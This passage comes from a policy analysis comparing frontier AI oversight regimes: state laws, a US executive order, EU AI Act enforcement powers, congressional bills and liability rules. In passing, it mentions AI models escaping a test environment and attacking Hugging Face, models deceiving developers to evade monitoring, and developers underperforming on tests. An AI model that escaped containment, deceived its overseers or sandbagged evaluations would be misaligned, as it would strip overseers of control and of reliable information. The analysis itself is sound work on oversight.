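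New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. But ARI points out that none of the three states requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. For example, METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework in November 2025, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53, but warned users that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

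### The American executive order: a secret standard

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, includes a standard, but the public cannot read it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that works roughly like this:

1. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks for hacking ability and sets a classified threshold.
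2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer, if it takes part in the scheme, for up to 30 days' access to the model.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before it goes to anyone else.

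The Federation objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the threshold were so high that a model able to break into power stations wasn't covered, the person best placed to notice the mistake would be the director who helped make it. Outside experts can't correct a threshold they aren't allowed to see. The order also lacks public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government turns down can't tell why.

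The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final say. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres have an advantage over most private evaluators because they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at resisting pressure from OpenAI than from the official whose work they were checking.

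The government has good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them what it is worried about. However, it could keep the questions secret and still publish the kinds of ability it tests, who sets the threshold and how a developer can appeal.

In practice, US officials have gone further than the order's voluntary terms. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on "unspecified criteria". According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). Lawmakers called the administration's approach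 "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

The developers involved may know more about the criteria than the public does. But a company that doesn't know why officials blocked its model can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

The government's testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. If the officials who decide on releases also supervise the testers, the testers may find it harder to report results those officials don't want.

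### What the European Commission can compel

The EU comes closest to combining a testing standard with consequences. Its code of practice sets a quality standard for evaluations, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that become stronger at each step:

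- **Article 91:** the Commission can demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or its scientific panel raises an alert.
- **Article 93:** it can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it.
- **Article 101:** it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

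For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of evaluations and fines. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 33% on a virology test, and the Commission suspects that the developer didn't try very hard. The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to change the system's state during a conversation. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must meet the deadline and must not impose limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. METR and other embedded evaluators have to negotiate for such access, and most get less.

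The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Otherwise the developer could find the test questions in its logs and train on them. But Anthropic found its hacking incidents by searching old records, so when this logging is off, evaluators will need to keep good records of their own.

When appointing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if new facts cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people with the most experience of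 testing leading models have worked with developers.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can add evidence in annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

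In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to, for example, public health.

None of these rules contains a pass mark. Under Article 93, the Commission can act on a serious systemic risk even if the model passed every test in the developer's framework. California can't do this under SB 53. But without a pass mark, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the risk was unacceptable.

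### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

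The Commission took a sharper tone after the summer's hacking incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

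It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI said that the attack on Hugging Face did not involve any model it was about to release. If the Act doesn't apply, the EU's strongest powers begin only after the stage at which several of the worst incidents so far have happened.

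The reported steps are all requests for information, the mildest of the Commission's formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers for when these are not enough. A slow start doesn't prove that the Commission is unwilling to go further. Christoph notes that its early Digital Services Act cases against large online platforms also led to no fines in the first year.

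A shortage of staff may be the bigger constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that got a letter. One report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030. The Commission has partly offset the shortage with outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 experts. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

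### Who has to report an incident?

A rule can require developers to report incidents without setting a pass mark for tests, but it must define an incident. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

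*California SB 53* (2025) defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it in California probably depends on that last category. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. The definition matters more for a company that would prefer to keep quiet, because the public wouldn't otherwise find out about near misses.

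These duties fall on developers, so an outside tester may have none. UK AISI reported its own incident within a week, but no British law on AI required it to. Mandatory incident reporting is another of the committee's ten gaps. Several of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by another company. A law could cover outside testers by requiring whoever runs a test to report any harm the test causes to outsiders, whether or not they made the model.

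### A scale, examiners and consequences

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal published in November 2026 without an author's name, separates the parts of a regime unusually clearly. It compares AI with nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, for which governments define the hazards and the safeguards each requires.

The first part is a hazard scale, or "rulebook". NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set safeguards for each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Teams of federal examiners, the "referee", would then work inside the leading companies with full access to their facilities and models. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly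 ignored warnings could face penalties and civil liability.

This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, because developers would no longer choose their own thresholds. But six months looks very optimistic. A laboratory can look up a known virus's biosafety level, but nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a new model is without tests that specialists are still working out, and for loss of control there isn't even an agreed measure.

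The consequences are also less complete than the rest of the proposal. They appear under a heading about AI for military and intelligence work, and the proposal doesn't clearly give examiners the power to stop a commercial release. An examiner who found a chatbot's safeguards too weak for its hazard level might have to rely on the company's cooperation.

Several bills in Congress do include such a power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

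- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make models meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before any advanced model could go on sale, and would rely on independent organisations for the checks.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent organisations and let the government block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards.

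Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A bill from Senators Schatz and Warner would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Anthropic's own proposed bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

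Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This determines who checks the developers, but the auditors still have no public standard to check them against.

### What liability adds

Liability means that a developer may have to pay the people its model harms. A fine goes to the government, so it doesn't compensate a company whose servers a model has damaged. Victims can also sue even if no regulator has noticed the problem, and a court can order the developer to hand over unpublished test records.

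In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a simple formula for this, named after Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction it would have made in the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose another month of testing would cost $5 million and lower the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $10 million, so skipping the tests would be careless.

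But nobody knows *P* without good tests. The unsigned November proposal makes a similar point, that courts face more uncertainty about liability without standards. With an agreed virology test and pass mark, a victim could show that the developer skipped the test or ignored a failure. A developer that passed could use the result in its defence, although following a standard doesn't always prove that a company took reasonable care.

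The SAFE AI Act would reduce this problem by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read this as strict liability, a company hacked by a model would only have to prove that the model did it and what the damage was, not that the developer's tests were poor. This form of liability can work without a testing standard, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no standard yet covers.

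Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would apply before anyone is hurt. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The developer, rather than a victim, would then have to produce the evidence.

Liability works best for moderate harms that victims can trace to a particular model. If an attacker used a chatbot to help cause a pandemic, it might be impossible to show which one they used, or whether the attack would have failed without it. The damage could also far exceed the developer's assets. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $100 billion one. For the very worst harms, someone therefore has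 to be able to stop the model's release.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who sets the bar | Who tests | Who checks | Who can sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Developers | Developers, and UK AISI by agreement | UK AISI, as far as developers allow | Nobody, under any law made for AI |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The developer | The state and the public, mostly from what the developer reports | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
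| Executive Order 14409 | National security officials, in secret | The government, with up to 30 days' access | Nobody outside the government | Nobody under the voluntary scheme, though officials have held up releases |
| EU AI Act | Each developer, subject to the Commission's objections | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office and its experts | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover, or a recall |
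| The unsigned November proposal | Federal agencies | Federal examiners | Federal examiners | Unclear for commercial models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary, who can block a release, and the courts |

The SAFE AI Act would stop developers from choosing the standard, but it would put the standards, the tests and the power to block a release largely in one department. The Federation's objection to the NSA director's role would apply to that department too. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills avoid some of this by using independent organisations, which would have to stay independent of the companies they check.

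### Standards first or consequences first?

Many advocates of binding rules think developers ignore standards that carry no consequences. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, told the Senate that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. ARI also argues that the three top developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises.

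Companies seem to follow voluntary standards until doing so becomes expensive, rather than ignoring them entirely. Developers have fixed flaws that government testers found, and most signatories of the Seoul commitments published a framework.

Consequences therefore have to be large enough to matter at that point. In purely financial terms, a penalty deters a developer only if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €50 million by skipping a month of tests. The largest European fine would be €600 million, so a chance of getting caught above about 8% would be enough. A single fine of $1 million in California would not be enough even if the developer were certain to get caught. A damaged reputation can cost far more than a fine, but only if the public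 finds out.

Penalties can also backfire when developers write their own standards. Suppose one developer promises to run a virology test before every release and to delay any model that scores above 35%, while another promises to "assess biological risks appropriately". Under a law like SB 53, the first developer is much easier to prosecute, so its lawyers will advise it to be vaguer next time. OpenAI, for example, would have faced no allegation about missing risk tiers if it had never promised any.

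Supporters of SB 53 can reply that developers must at least cover certain topics, and that customers, journalists and legislators can see when their answers are vague. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. The state could remove much of the incentive to be vague by requiring measurable thresholds, even if it didn't set them itself. That seems better than dropping the penalties, which would make developers' precise promises unenforceable.

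A common argument against putting tests into law is that they go out of date quickly. A hacking test with a budget of 1 million tokens would already be too lenient, and Active Site's laboratory trial was outdated for new models by the time researchers had reanalysed it. A legislature that wrote either into a statute might take years to correct it, and until then developers could meet the legal standard by passing the old test.

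But a law can set the duty and let another body decide the test and change it over time. The EU does this by requiring methods that are "state of the art", so the standard rises as research improves. A developer therefore can't be sure that this year's method will satisfy the regulator next year, and the regulator needs enough experts to know what the state of the art is.

Legal duties that depend on unfinished standards can be delayed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards that were supposed to explain them weren't ready. Christoph describes the Commission's proposal to delay the duties for that reason. The delay became law in July and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators don't have to make every duty wait for standards. Developers can report incidents, keep records and give examiners access to their models before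 anyone has agreed on a pass mark, and what the examiners learn would help in choosing one.
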